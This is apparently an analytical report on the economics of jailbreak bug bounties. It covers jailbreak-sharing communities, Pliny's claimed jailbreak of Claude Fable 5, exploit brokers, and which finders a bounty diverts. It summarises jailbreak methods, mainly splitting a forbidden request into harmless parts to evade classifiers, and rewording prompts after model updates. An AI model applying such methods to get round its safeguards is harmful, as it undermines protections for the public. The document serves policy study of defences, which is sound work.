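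Jailbreaking was also much easier then. Most participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 92 people with varied backgrounds write jailbreak prompts. Those without technical training often succeeded, although people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better. In Anthropic's challenge two years later, participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak. People may be less willing to give away a jailbreak that took that much work than one that took an afternoon, so hobbyists probably supply fewer jailbreaks for well-defended models than for weak ones.

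### How jailbreak prompts spread

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared during ChatGPT's first year on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Nearly all the jailbreaks on FlowGPT, one of the largest sites, were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the study shows how an early community worked but provides little evidence of which attacks would succeed today.

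The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of them (79%) shared only one. But 28 accounts kept improving and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and they shared about nine each. If none of those jailbreaks overlap, 3% of the accounts supplied about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. The most productive account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

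A bounty that reached those 28 people would therefore have reached a good share of the supply, for much less than it would cost to pay everyone. But the other 82% would still have been available to anyone who wanted a jailbreak. To cut off the gray market, a developer would have needed to win over hundreds of people who had each posted one prompt and perhaps never thought of themselves as researchers.

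To see which ideas lasted, Shen and colleagues sorted prompts with similar wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups were small, with an average of two accounts sharing each one over 42 days. The larger groups lasted an average of 208 days, with 24 accounts sharing each one. The researchers think the most effective prompts spread furthest because users copied and modified them.

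Some of this copying turned hobbyists' work into products. Prompts typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. By late 2023 these websites accounted for more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts, and users had begun combining the prompts with models to make ready-to-use chatbots. Lin and colleagues found 198 free malicious chatbots on two sites, one of which was FlowGPT. Someone who posted a prompt for fun could thus supply a malicious service without knowing its operator or being paid.

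The finders could also help keep a product working after a developer changed its model. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts Shen and colleagues tested dropped to a success rate below 10%. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and replacing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%. The model had no modern classifiers around it, but these figures show why public prompts and a little rewriting could be enough for a seller in 2023.

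But people didn't always want their jailbreaks to spread. Some Discord users asked others not to post prompts on public sites, where OpenAI might notice them. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The Discord users apparently wanted the jailbreaks to keep working. Publishing them for credit or reporting them to the developer would have defeated that purpose, so a bounty would have had to pay these users for losing access.

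A group will struggle to keep a jailbreak secret once someone offers money for it. Suppose 20 people share one on a private server, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it for a bounty in a given month. The chance that at least one of them reports it that month is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). But the bounty has to cover that jailbreak, and the current biology programs wouldn't have covered many of the prompts in the study. One family of prompts that appeared only on FlowGPT seems to have had an erotic purpose. When Shen and colleagues used one of them to ask ChatGPT for campaign emails, the model refused on the ground that its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires."

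### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker is anonymous and uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), an Argentine news report that draws partly on a profile in *Time*, says he began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. He now runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together.

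If that account is right, the companies could once have had his reports for free, and they lost him by not replying. Unanswered reports are also the most common complaint among software bug hunters. The problem hasn't gone away. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in 2025. With a finder like him, a company might gain more from employing someone to read the reports than from raising the bounty.

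Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within 48 hours Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek, he said he had used several AI agents to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots as evidence, along with what he claimed was the model's system prompt. He told his followers that the most effective method was to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and then combine the answers.

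Anthropic replied that he had not broken its main safeguards. It said some of the answers in the screenshots hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had gotten past the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

Part of the disagreement is about which defense Pliny had beaten. He had coaxed the model into continuing after it objected, which Anthropic described as a known weakness of nearly all language models. Talking the model out of a refusal doesn't switch off its classifiers. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about splitting requests, because splitting is meant to give the classifiers nothing suspicious to catch. How much the jailbreak matters depends on whether the reassembled answers would have helped an attacker,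 and Anthropic says they wouldn't have.

Some of the screenshots may show answers from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, and Infobae reports that Pliny listed a modified version of it among his tools. Outsiders can't tell which model wrote the answers, because Pliny chose which screenshots to publish and only Anthropic can see its usage records.

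Pliny got recognition without a ruling on whether his claim was true. Infobae covered the claim that Friday. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, stated that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days." A commenter below the post called Pliny "a wandering Diogenes in the digital agora." A bounty pays only if the developer accepts the report, but a jailbreaker who publishes only has to convince an audience, most of whom can't check the answers either.

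He probably gave up little money by publishing. Anthropic's paid program covered only biology, which wasn't among the topics he named. Anthropic would also have judged his submission, and it thought his examples showed nothing dangerous. Even with a much higher cap, he would have traded a near-certain audience for a small chance of a payment he couldn't talk about.

### When a finder wants credit

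A bounty has to be larger to attract someone who could get public credit instead, as Dana's case shows. In the earlier example, she had a 10% chance of earning Anthropic's $35,000, so the offer is worth $3,500 to her. Suppose she would give up $8,000 to be known as the person who broke the newest Claude model. At the same odds, the bounty would have to be more than $80,000, over twice the current cap, before she preferred it to publishing.

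Anthropic could also change her mind without paying more for each jailbreak. If a better admissions process raised her odds of earning the $35,000 to 25%, the reward would be worth $8,750 to her, slightly more than the credit. Or Anthropic could let her publish once it had fixed the problem, whether or not her report won a reward. If delayed credit is still worth $6,000 to her, the whole offer is worth $9,500 even at the old odds. Publication would give other attackers some ideas, but software companies and researchers accepted the same tradeoff when they settled on coordinated disclosure.

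None of this works on someone who objects to secrecy. The participant who wanted to expose Sam Altman's lack of control would defeat his own purpose by signing the agreement, and a larger payment might only convince him that the company had something to hide. Developers can still learn from people like him because they publish what they find. Inie and colleagues say that model developers came to use the accounts and collections of a few prominent jailbreakers as a resource.

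Publishing a jailbreak helps both the gray market and the developer, but it hurts anyone hoping to sell one. The operator of a malicious chatbot can use the technique for free, as EscapeGPT's seller may have done. Dana can't charge much for a prompt when a similar one is on Reddit. Hobbyists who publish jailbreaks therefore serve part of a bounty's purpose by making it harder to earn a living selling them. But they also lower costs for the services that use jailbreaks, most of all when the jailbreaks are for the weakly defended models those services prefer.

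Credit can also lead to money, because a famous jailbreaker can earn a living from his reputation. Infobae says that Pliny has received funding from the investor Marc Andreessen and has worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. A talented newcomer might reasonably see publishing as the start of a career. A developer that pays for jailbreaks in secret then has to offer enough to outweigh years of possible contracts as well as a few days of attention.

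### Hobbyists in paid contests

Many hobbyists will take money when a contest offers it, which is the main reason to doubt that recognition and bounties attract different people. Gray Swan's contest, for example, has a community of about 15,000 members. Pliny joined Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025. According to VentureBeat, he and other players passed some levels on the opening day because of a bug in the interface, without jailbreaking the model.

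But he joined before Anthropic announced any prizes, and few of the other entrants can have come for the money. According to a footnote in Anthropic's results, the 339 participants were only those who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 users took part, and they spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Counting everyone's hours lowers the average pay from just under $15 an hour to at most $5.50.

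Participation in the challenge resembles the pattern on Reddit and Discord, where most people shared one prompt and a few kept going for months. The 339 people who passed a question spent an average of about 11 hours each on the challenge, while the other 13,600 spent roughly half an hour each.

Anthropic doesn't say how many participants were hobbyists, or how many joined after it announced the prizes. Daily figures would help show how much the money mattered, though press coverage was also attracting people that week. The prizes may have persuaded the most skilled participants to keep going. Nobody cleared all eight levels until the sixth day, and $20,000 gave participants who had been stuck for several evenings more reason to continue.

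Anthropic also publicly thanked by name all five people behind the challenge's four winning entries, and described in general terms which strategies had worked. A contest like this offers hobbyists a game, money and recognition together. The challenge's popularity is good evidence that enthusiasts will accept a developer's money, but weaker evidence that they will keep quiet in return.

The earlier test of Anthropic's prototype is closer to a normal bounty, because participants were invited and the only advertised reward was money. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times, so a private offer can clearly attract skilled labor. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether any of them would otherwise have sold or published a jailbreak.

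## What happened when software bounties met exploit brokers

Since 2016, someone who finds a way to take over an iPhone has been able to sell it to an exploit broker or report it to Apple for a bounty. Brokers have consistently advertised payouts several times as large as Apple's. Yet Apple (2025) says it has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since it opened its program to the public in 2020. Whether AI developers can also attract reports while paying less than the gray market depends on why researchers accept less from Apple and on whether jailbreaks sell the way iPhone exploits do.

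### How brokers pay

Brokers deal mostly in zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't know about, and in working code that exploits them. Zerodium, which opened in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price list. According to Fortune (2015), it bought flaws from outside researchers and sold them to the highest bidder, such as a spy agency or another company, without telling the vendor. Zerodium based its prices on how popular and well defended the target was and how reliably the exploit worked. It promised to check submissions within a week and could pay in installments.

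Brokers who pay in installments commonly stop paying if the vendor patches the flaw, which gives the researcher a reason to keep quiet. Fortune (2016) reported that the broker Exodus Intelligence offered a possible quarterly bonus for silence on top of its prices. Brokers want exclusivity because a flaw loses its value to their customers once the vendor learns of it, and selling it to a second buyer makes that more likely.

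Installments also make the advertised price worth less to the researcher. Suppose a broker agrees to pay $6 million in 12 equal monthly installments, starting immediately, but stops paying if the vendor fixes the flaw. If the chance of a fix is 10% a month, the researcher can expect about $3.6 million. If it is 24% a month, the expected total is only about $2 million, which is what Apple now offers for the most valuable kind of exploit. A researcher who expects a quick fix could reasonably choose a bounty a third the size of the broker's price.

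A researcher who reports a flaw for a bounty usually wants the vendor to fix it quickly. Apple used to pay rewards only when a fix became available, so a slow fix delayed the payment.

Some buyers combine the two arrangements. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company TrendAI, buys exclusive rights to flaws and bans anyone who breaks exclusivity, but it works to protect users until the vendor has a patch. It will withhold researchers' names from the vendor on request, but they must identify themselves to the Initiative, partly so that it avoids paying criminals. A researcher can sell a flaw to a third party this way and still get it fixed, much as a jailbreaker can through 0DIN.

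### Apple's bounty and the brokers' prices

Apple's first bounty, in 2016, resembled today's bounties for biology jailbreaks. It was invitation-only and paid up to $200,000. That September, Zerodium tripled its standing price for an iPhone exploit to $1.5 million, more than seven times Apple's maximum, according to The Hacker News.

| Date | Advertised broker price | Apple's highest reward before bonuses |
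|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Up to $1 million for an iPhone (Zerodium) | No bounty |
| September 2016 | Up to $1.5 million for an iPhone (Zerodium) | $200,000, by invitation |
| April 2024 | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone (Crowdfense) | $1 million |
| 2025 | Up to $20 million for any smartphone (Advanced Security Solutions) | $1 million, then $2 million from November |

Crowdfense, a broker founded in 2017, offered up to $3 million in 2019 for a complete phone exploit. The 2024 iPhone price comes from 9to5Mac, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports a higher price, $9 million, for an exploit that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim. Crowdfense offered much less for most items on the list. According to Security Affairs, payments started at $10,000, and Crowdfense priced incomplete exploits case by case.

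In its latest increase, announced in October 2025, Apple doubled the reward for a "zero-click" attack, one that takes over a phone remotely without the owner doing anything, from $1 million to $2 million. It also raised the reward for a one-click attack from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple said that the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop. It therefore moved money toward complete, working exploits and reduced rewards for kinds of attack that it rarely sees.

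In 2024, Crowdfense's price for iPhone exploits was five to seven times Apple's maximum reward. Apple has since raised its maximum, and the same Crowdfense price is now two and a half to three and a half times as high. But this compares Apple's current reward with a price list from 18 months earlier, and Crowdfense may have changed its prices since. The $20 million offer is ten times Apple's current maximum. A researcher quoted in *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* said he wouldn't sell to the company making that offer because it doesn't disclose who is behind it.

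The few known payments are well below these advertised maximums. Crowdfense said in 2018 that it had bought four exploits in two months for $4.5 million, or about $1.1 million each. The Russian broker Operation Zero bought eight exploits for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defense contractor, had stolen those exploits from his employer. Honest sellers probably get more, because a thief is in a poor position to bargain.

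Apple's payments are also much smaller than its maximum. Its totals average about $44,000 per researcher since 2020, and the largest individual rewards it mentions are $500,000. New bonuses could raise a payment above $5 million, but Apple said this was unlikely, according to SecurityWeek.

Some of these brokers are no longer options for a researcher. Zerodium took down its website in January 2025 and has closed. Its closure doesn't show that bounties outcompeted the brokers, since new firms were offering much more by then. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero that generally bar Americans from dealing with it. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, describes the sanctions as the first enforcement of an American law against foreign theft of trade secrets.

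### Whether higher pay brings more reports

Economists use elasticity to measure how supply responds to price. It is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. If doubling a bounty doubles the number of reports, the elasticity is 1, and if it brings only 20% more, the elasticity is 0.2.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, published the first academic estimate of how bug hunters respond to bounty size. They used monthly data on HackerOne programs from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports, and estimated how the number of valid reports changed with the average bounty. After allowing for the program's age, the company's size and industry, and other differences, they found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program, meaning that a 10% higher bounty went with about 1% to 2% more valid reports.

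In Sridhar and Ng's main model, doubling the bounty brings in about half an extra valid report a month, and the median program received four. They conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money, which is good news for companies that can't pay much. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The main weakness of Sridhar and Ng's study is that they couldn't measure how serious the bugs were. Companies pay more for serious bugs, which take longer to find, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports even if every hunter responds strongly to money. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate of hunters' response to money too low. Their statistical corrections also didn't cover the bounty, so they can't rule out that some companies raised their bounties because they were getting fewer reports.

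They also found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had suggested that hunters are less likely to report flaws that criminals can easily turn into money, which could explain the difference. If so, some hunters compare a bounty with a criminal's offer. But financial companies may simply have better security, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

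Google gave researchers a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 after more than a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, excluding duplicate reports and bugs found through special grants and events. In the table, Tier 0 covers products where a flaw could have global impact, and "high merit" means that Google's reviewers marked the report as exceptional. The monthly Tier 0 counts are calculated from other figures in the paper.

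| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About 124% | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to what Sridhar and Ng found. Google paid about $53,000 a month in rewards for these bugs before the increase and about $202,000 a month afterward. The difference works out to roughly $11,500 for each of the 13 extra bugs. Much of the added money presumably went to people who would have reported anyway.

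Reports of the most valuable bugs seem to have responded more to higher rewards, but the numbers are small. Google received about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. A few lucky finds could change the elasticity a lot, which is why its interval is so wide. Google also redrew its product categories in July 2024, so relabeling may account for some of the rise. High-merit reports tripled too, so relabeling is less likely to explain all of it. For high-severity bugs, however, the elasticity is hardly higher than for all bugs, so whether higher pay brings in better reports depends on how one defines "better."

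Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, separate from any existing trend. They found one for Tier 0 bugs but couldn't confirm one for bugs overall. Two other Google programs that left their reward tables unchanged had no significant rise. But the average payment in those programs also rose by 76%, presumably because of which bugs happened to be reported, so average payments are a noisy measure of price.

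The number of newcomers to Google's main program stayed about the same after the increase, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and researchers already in the program found more of the top bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that bounty programs attract both professionals, who treat the rewards as income and go where the pay is good, and people who come across a bug and report it if the payment covers their trouble.

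Neither study shows whether a bounty takes exploits away from brokers. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell where the productive newcomers came from or check what brokers were offering at the time. Brokers buy only a narrow range of flaws, so many of the flaws reported to Google probably had no other buyer. The researchers all worked at Google and used its private data, which outsiders can't check.

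### Whether defenders should try to match brokers

Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, has long argued that defenders shouldn't try to match what attackers pay. An intelligence agency pays for what an exploit lets it learn, so a broker can usually outbid a vendor that raises its bounty. The vendor also has to deal with every way in, while the attacker needs only one. If ten exploits would each open a phone and agencies would pay $7 million for any of them, the vendor would need about $70 million to buy them all. Very large bounties could also tempt the vendor's own engineers to leave and hunt for bugs, leaving fewer people to fix the growing number of bugs reported.

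In 2015 Moussouris presented a model of the zero-day market that she had developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. It simulated how flaws accumulate and how attackers and defenders use them up. BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) summarizes the model's conclusion as "the vulnerability market cannot be determined by price alone." In the model, bounties mostly removed flaws that were easy to find. Defenders did better by paying for tools that find whole classes of flaws, eWeek reported. These findings showed limits of the bounty programs sold by HackerOne, where Moussouris was then chief policy officer.

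A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, such as how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne's summary of the research, adds that bounties still help find flaws faster, especially in less mature software.

Apple's case for paying more starts with its improved defenses. As phones become harder to break into, researchers need more time to find each exploit, so a fixed reward pays them less per hour. A higher bounty can help even when a broker wins the sale, because it forces the broker to pay more. With $30 million, Crowdfense could buy ten exploits at $3 million each but only four at $7 million. Bidding up the market, as Moussouris describes it, therefore also raises attackers' costs.

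The price history only weakly supports the idea that bounties drive up broker prices. Zerodium tripled its price within weeks of Apple's first bounty, but Apple had also just released a new version of its phone software. Crowdfense's later increase, from $3 million to at least $5 million, can't have been a response to Apple's 2025 rewards. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* attributes the rise in prices partly to growing demand. Brokers seem able to raise prices without prompting from vendors, which supports Moussouris's view that vendors can't win on price alone.

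Her claim that bounties mostly collect easy flaws fits Google's results less well. The 2024 increase brought in more of the bugs Google most wanted, though we don't know whether attackers had any of them. Reports of these bugs tapered off in late 2025, possibly because researchers had already found most of the ones within their reach, which would be a success for Google.

Neither study measured whether bounties draw engineers away from fixing flaws. Apple's payments average less than $9,000 a year per researcher, so few people would give up a salary for them. A $2 million reward might still tempt an exceptional engineer. Exploit money did tempt at least one insider, Williams, but it came from a broker.

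A shortage of people to fix bugs is now also a problem because AI tools have made reports much easier to produce. In 2025, bounty programs received so many worthless reports that reviewers sometimes couldn't keep up. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that programs will increasingly pay for reports that save reviewers work, and cites Google's recent changes to its Android and Chrome rewards as an early sign. Raising every reward could make the overload worse. Google avoided part of this problem in 2024 by raising its top rewards the most and leaving those for its lowest-priority products unchanged.

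### Which lessons carry over to jailbreaks

The biggest difference between the two markets is that people who find software flaws can sell them to governments through lawful companies. Crowdfense says it buys only exploits that help agencies lawfully get information from specific targets, which may reassure a researcher who would never sell to a criminal. Dana has no documented buyer of this kind for her jailbreak. The best-documented forum seller took in only about $5,600 a month, so the brokers' multimillion-dollar prices don't apply to jailbreaks. Zero-days were also hard to sell without organized buyers. WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss site that began auctioning them in 2007, within a year was considering closing because it had too few paying customers. But a single broker that started listing jailbreaks could quickly change Dana's options.

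The brokers' practice of paying for exclusivity applies only partly to jailbreaks. An agency can keep an exploit secret by using it on a few chosen targets, but a jailbreak-as-a-service operator exposes his prompt to the developer with every request, so exclusive use protects him less. He could still copy the brokers' installments by paying Dana monthly for as long as her prompt works, which would give her a reason not to sell it elsewhere or report it. Developers could also learn from Exodus, which was willing to pay extra for silence. Anthropic and OpenAI demand silence from everyone who joins their biology programs, including people who earn nothing.

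Jailbreaks are less durable than phone exploits because a developer can fix one for all its users at once. Long installment contracts would therefore be worth much less to researchers. If the chance of a fix is 50% a month, as in the earlier example of a jailbreak seller, the $6 million installment contract is worth about $1 million to the researcher. A bounty paid promptly can therefore compete with a much higher gray-market price.

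The evidence on skill applies best to universal jailbreaks of well-defended models, which take a lot of specialized work, like the bugs for which Google's bounty increase had the most effect. Jailbreaking a weak model is closer to finding an ordinary bug, and many people do it for fun, so extra money probably makes less difference. If OpenAI had been getting five qualifying jailbreaks a year before it doubled its bounty to $50,000, the increase would bring one more a year with an elasticity of 0.2, or nearly seven more with 1.34, Google's figure for high-merit reports. But part of Google's gain came from talented newcomers, who could send in a report without the application that OpenAI requires.

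Software researchers can prove what they've found much more easily than jailbreak researchers can. Apple now hides markers called Target Flags in its operating systems, which a researcher can capture only by gaining a particular level of control over the device. Apple can check a captured flag automatically and use it to set the reward, so it can pay before it has a fix. A biology jailbreak has to satisfy a rubric that the researcher can't see, so Apple's success with large rewards may not carry over to jailbreaks unless developers make grading more predictable. The automated grader in Anthropic's public challenge was a step in that direction. Software researchers can also prove an exploit more easily to a private buyer. They can let an established broker test it before paying, because the broker's business depends on future sellers trusting it, whereas Dana can't safely show her prompt to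 an anonymous forum buyer.

Finally, a buyer of phone exploits has few substitutes. An agency that wants to read someone's messages may have to break into the phone that person uses, even if another model would be easier. Most buyers of jailbreaks can switch to a weakly defended model or an uncensored one, so Moussouris's warning that attackers will always outbid defenders doesn't apply to ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI's $50,000 bounty, which covers only biology, already equals about nine months' revenue for the forum seller. Her warning is more relevant to jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills no free model has, because a government might pay a great deal for one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advertises any payment for those.

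## Whom capped, invitation-only programs divert

A bounty diverts a finder only if it changes what she does. Leaving publication aside for now, a finder who weighs only her own interests should report a jailbreak if:

chance of winning × award + credit + legal safety > chance of being paid × sale price − expected cost of arrest

For a researcher choosing between a bounty and a gray-market sale, the bounty's credit and legal safety are worth whatever she would pay for them. Legal safety here means permission to test the model, and the risk of arrest for selling counts only against the gray-market sale.

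Suppose Dana has a 10% chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000 award, which makes it worth $3,500 to her. She also values permission to test at $1,000 and being able to say she takes part in the program at another $1,000, so reporting is worth $5,500. A buyer offers her $7,000, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance he will pay, and a 2% chance of legal trouble that would cost her $100,000. Selling is worth $3,500 minus $2,000, or $1,500, so she reports.

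But the award didn't change her decision. If Anthropic offered the same permission and credit without money, reporting would still be worth $2,000 to her, which is more than she expects from a sale. Among finders who otherwise resemble Dana, the $35,000 award diverts only those who expect between $2,000 and $5,500 from a sale.

Leo, another hypothetical finder, has the same odds of winning but has sold to one buyer for years. He is 90% sure of being paid and isn't worried about the police, so he expects $6,300 from the same $7,000 offer. He doesn't care about credit or permission. To get his report, Anthropic would have to raise the award above $63,000 or his chance of winning above 18%.

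### Selling first and reporting later

Dana could also sell the jailbreak on Monday and report it on Tuesday. If nobody else reports it in between, she gets the combined value of both choices, $7,000.

If Dana sold a jailbreak and also reported it to the developer, the buyer would have trouble catching her. He would notice when the prompt stopped working, but developers keep reports confidential, so he couldn't tell whether Dana had reported it, a stranger had, or a routine classifier update had blocked it. Buyers who expect sellers to do this will offer less, or pay monthly, as exploit brokers do, so that a seller who reports loses her remaining payments.

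The developer can't see an anonymous sale either. It could search old traffic for the technique before paying, and Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among its program's aims. But if the technique turned up in a stranger's account, Dana could say that someone else had found it independently. If Anthropic paid her, it would have bought a report without preventing the sale, and she would look the same as an honest reporter in its records.

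### What it costs to divert one seller

Suppose 100 finders each have a universal jailbreak. Without a bounty, 80 would report it, 15 would publish it and 5 would sell it. A bounty program persuades two of the sellers to report instead, but the 15 publishers still publish. The program pays 82 people $35,000 each, or $2.87 million in total, which is about $1.4 million for each diverted seller.

The result depends heavily on the mix of finders. The bounty diverts 40% of sellers in every row of the table except the second, where it diverts all of them.

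| Would report anyway | Would publish | Would sell | Sellers diverted | Total paid | Cost per diverted seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 2 | $2.87 million | $1.4 million |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 5 | $2.98 million | $595,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 12 | $2.17 million | $181,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 24 | $1.54 million | $64,000 |

If only 5 in 100 finders are sellers, a program that diverts all of them still pays $595,000 per seller. That is more than three times what a much less persuasive program pays per diverted seller if 30 in 100 finders are sellers. A developer that wants to divert sales should therefore consider who hears of its bounty and who may join, as well as the size of the award.

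In the earlier example, a report that lowered the chance of an $18 million suspension by one percentage point was worth $180,000 to the developer. If preventing a sale costs $1.4 million, it would have to lower that chance by about eight points to be worth the cost.

No developer is known to have had close to 82 winners, so the totals are unrealistic and the ratio is more useful. In the first row, one payment in 41 goes to a diverted seller, so a program with five winners a year would take about eight years to divert one. The calculation also counts the other 80 payments as wasted. That is too harsh, because some of those winners would never have spent weeks looking for a jailbreak without the prospect of an award, and the developer learns something from each report.

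### Whom each barrier keeps out

Anthropic started its program by invitation to refine its process and give participants timely feedback, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The company looked for experienced researchers and people who had shown they could jailbreak models. Requiring a track record saves staff time, but the easiest record to show is a history of reporting flaws. Dana doesn't have one, and Leo can't list his sales as experience.

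Suppose vetting admits 75% of the people who would report anyway but only 20% of the sellers the bounty would divert. In the first row of the table, the developer would pay an average of 60 reporters and 0.4 sellers. Its bill would fall by about a quarter, to $2.11 million, but the cost per diverted seller would rise from $1.4 million to $5.3 million.

Identity checks deter people with something to hide. OpenAI asks for a name and requires an existing ChatGPT account, while Anthropic has participants open an account with an email address from HackerOne. Someone like Leo would give the developer a name it could connect to his past activity. Hobbyists who use pseudonyms may also object, though Pliny's reported work with OpenAI suggests that a developer can work with someone whose real name isn't public. An intermediary could check a finder's identity without passing it on, as the Zero Day Initiative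 does for software flaws.

Sanctions make it illegal for developers to pay some finders, so raising the award won't attract them. American companies generally can't pay people whom the US government has sanctioned, or residents of countries under a near-total embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. Most people in Russia are not personally sanctioned, but restrictions on Russian banks can make it hard to pay them. These barriers probably exclude a larger share of sellers than of reporters, since some of the criminal trade takes place on Russian-language forums.

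Requiring secrecy mainly excludes people who would publish. It doesn't deter Leo, who was going to keep quiet anyway. Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws are much looser. It says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for written confirmation.

Anthropic has a reason to be stricter about jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is public. By that measure, a non-disclosure agreement makes each reported jailbreak less dangerous. But some finders will refuse to sign and will post their jailbreaks online instead, which makes those jailbreaks more dangerous.

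Discretionary grading lowers the expected award for everyone, but it matters most to people with another offer. Someone who would report for nothing will probably put up with an unpredictable grader, while someone with a buyer can sell the jailbreak instead. Anthropic's severity scale could make decisions easier to predict, but it doesn't apply to the biology reports that earn money.

### What is known about the winners

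The fullest public record comes from Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, which was open to anyone. Anthropic named the winners, and HackerOne published a statement from one of them, Salia Asanova. She wrote about the value of collaboration and how testing methods can keep up with smarter models, but not about what she would otherwise have done with a jailbreak. People who accept prizes publicly look more like reporters than sellers, but a seller whom the bounty had diverted would have little reason to tell HackerOne.

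At least $25,000 of the $55,000 that Anthropic paid can't have diverted anyone, because the company hadn't promised that money when the winners submitted their entries. The winners also attacked a demonstration model that was online for only a week. Without the contest, they might have had no jailbreak to sell, since they probably developed much of their technique for it. The contest is good evidence that a developer can attract skilled work, but it provides little evidence about whether that work kept any jailbreaks off the gray market.

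Even less is known about the invitation-only programs. In the prototype test, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), more than 1,000 hours of testing before that model's release also found none. The testing included an external bounty, but the article doesn't say how many of those hours it accounted for.

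Anthropic's terms require participants to get permission before disclosing "any other information related to the Program," which seems to include having won a bounty. The public therefore probably wouldn't know if the program had diverted several sellers from the gray market.

Better evidence on who reports without money comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. Stenberg, curl's founder, says in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program uncovered 87 confirmed flaws, about one a month, and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. He expected the best researchers to keep reporting without a reward, and a few had already declined the money.

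He seems to have been right. A few months later, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice as many as in 2025, and that their quality was higher than ever. He expected the project to publish its thirtieth flaw of 2026 before the middle of the year, which is about five a month, mostly without a reward.

AI tools had also made flaws much easier to find by then. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, nearly every report showed signs of AI help. Curl might have received more good reports if it had kept paying. The people who reported without pay may also have given up little, since curl's recent flaws have all been low or medium severity and probably had few other buyers. Curl's experience suggests that the "would report anyway" group can be large, at least when nobody is offering its members much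 money.

Developers could collect better evidence themselves. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends internal studies of how much the programs help, since the programs may make almost no difference. For example, a developer could admit half of its borderline applicants by lottery, then compare how often admitted and rejected applicants published jailbreaks and how often each group's techniques appeared in customer traffic. The comparison would miss most private sales, but it could show whether the program diverts people who would otherwise publish.

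### What developers say the programs are for

Anthropic gives four aims for its program: finding universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems, continuously assessing its safeguards, testing whether its monitoring detects attacks, and encouraging people to use one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. It doesn't claim to be outbidding criminals. Earlier rounds were even more clearly tests. In 2024 Anthropic gave participants early access to a safeguard it hadn't yet deployed, and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the May 2025 round as a stress test.

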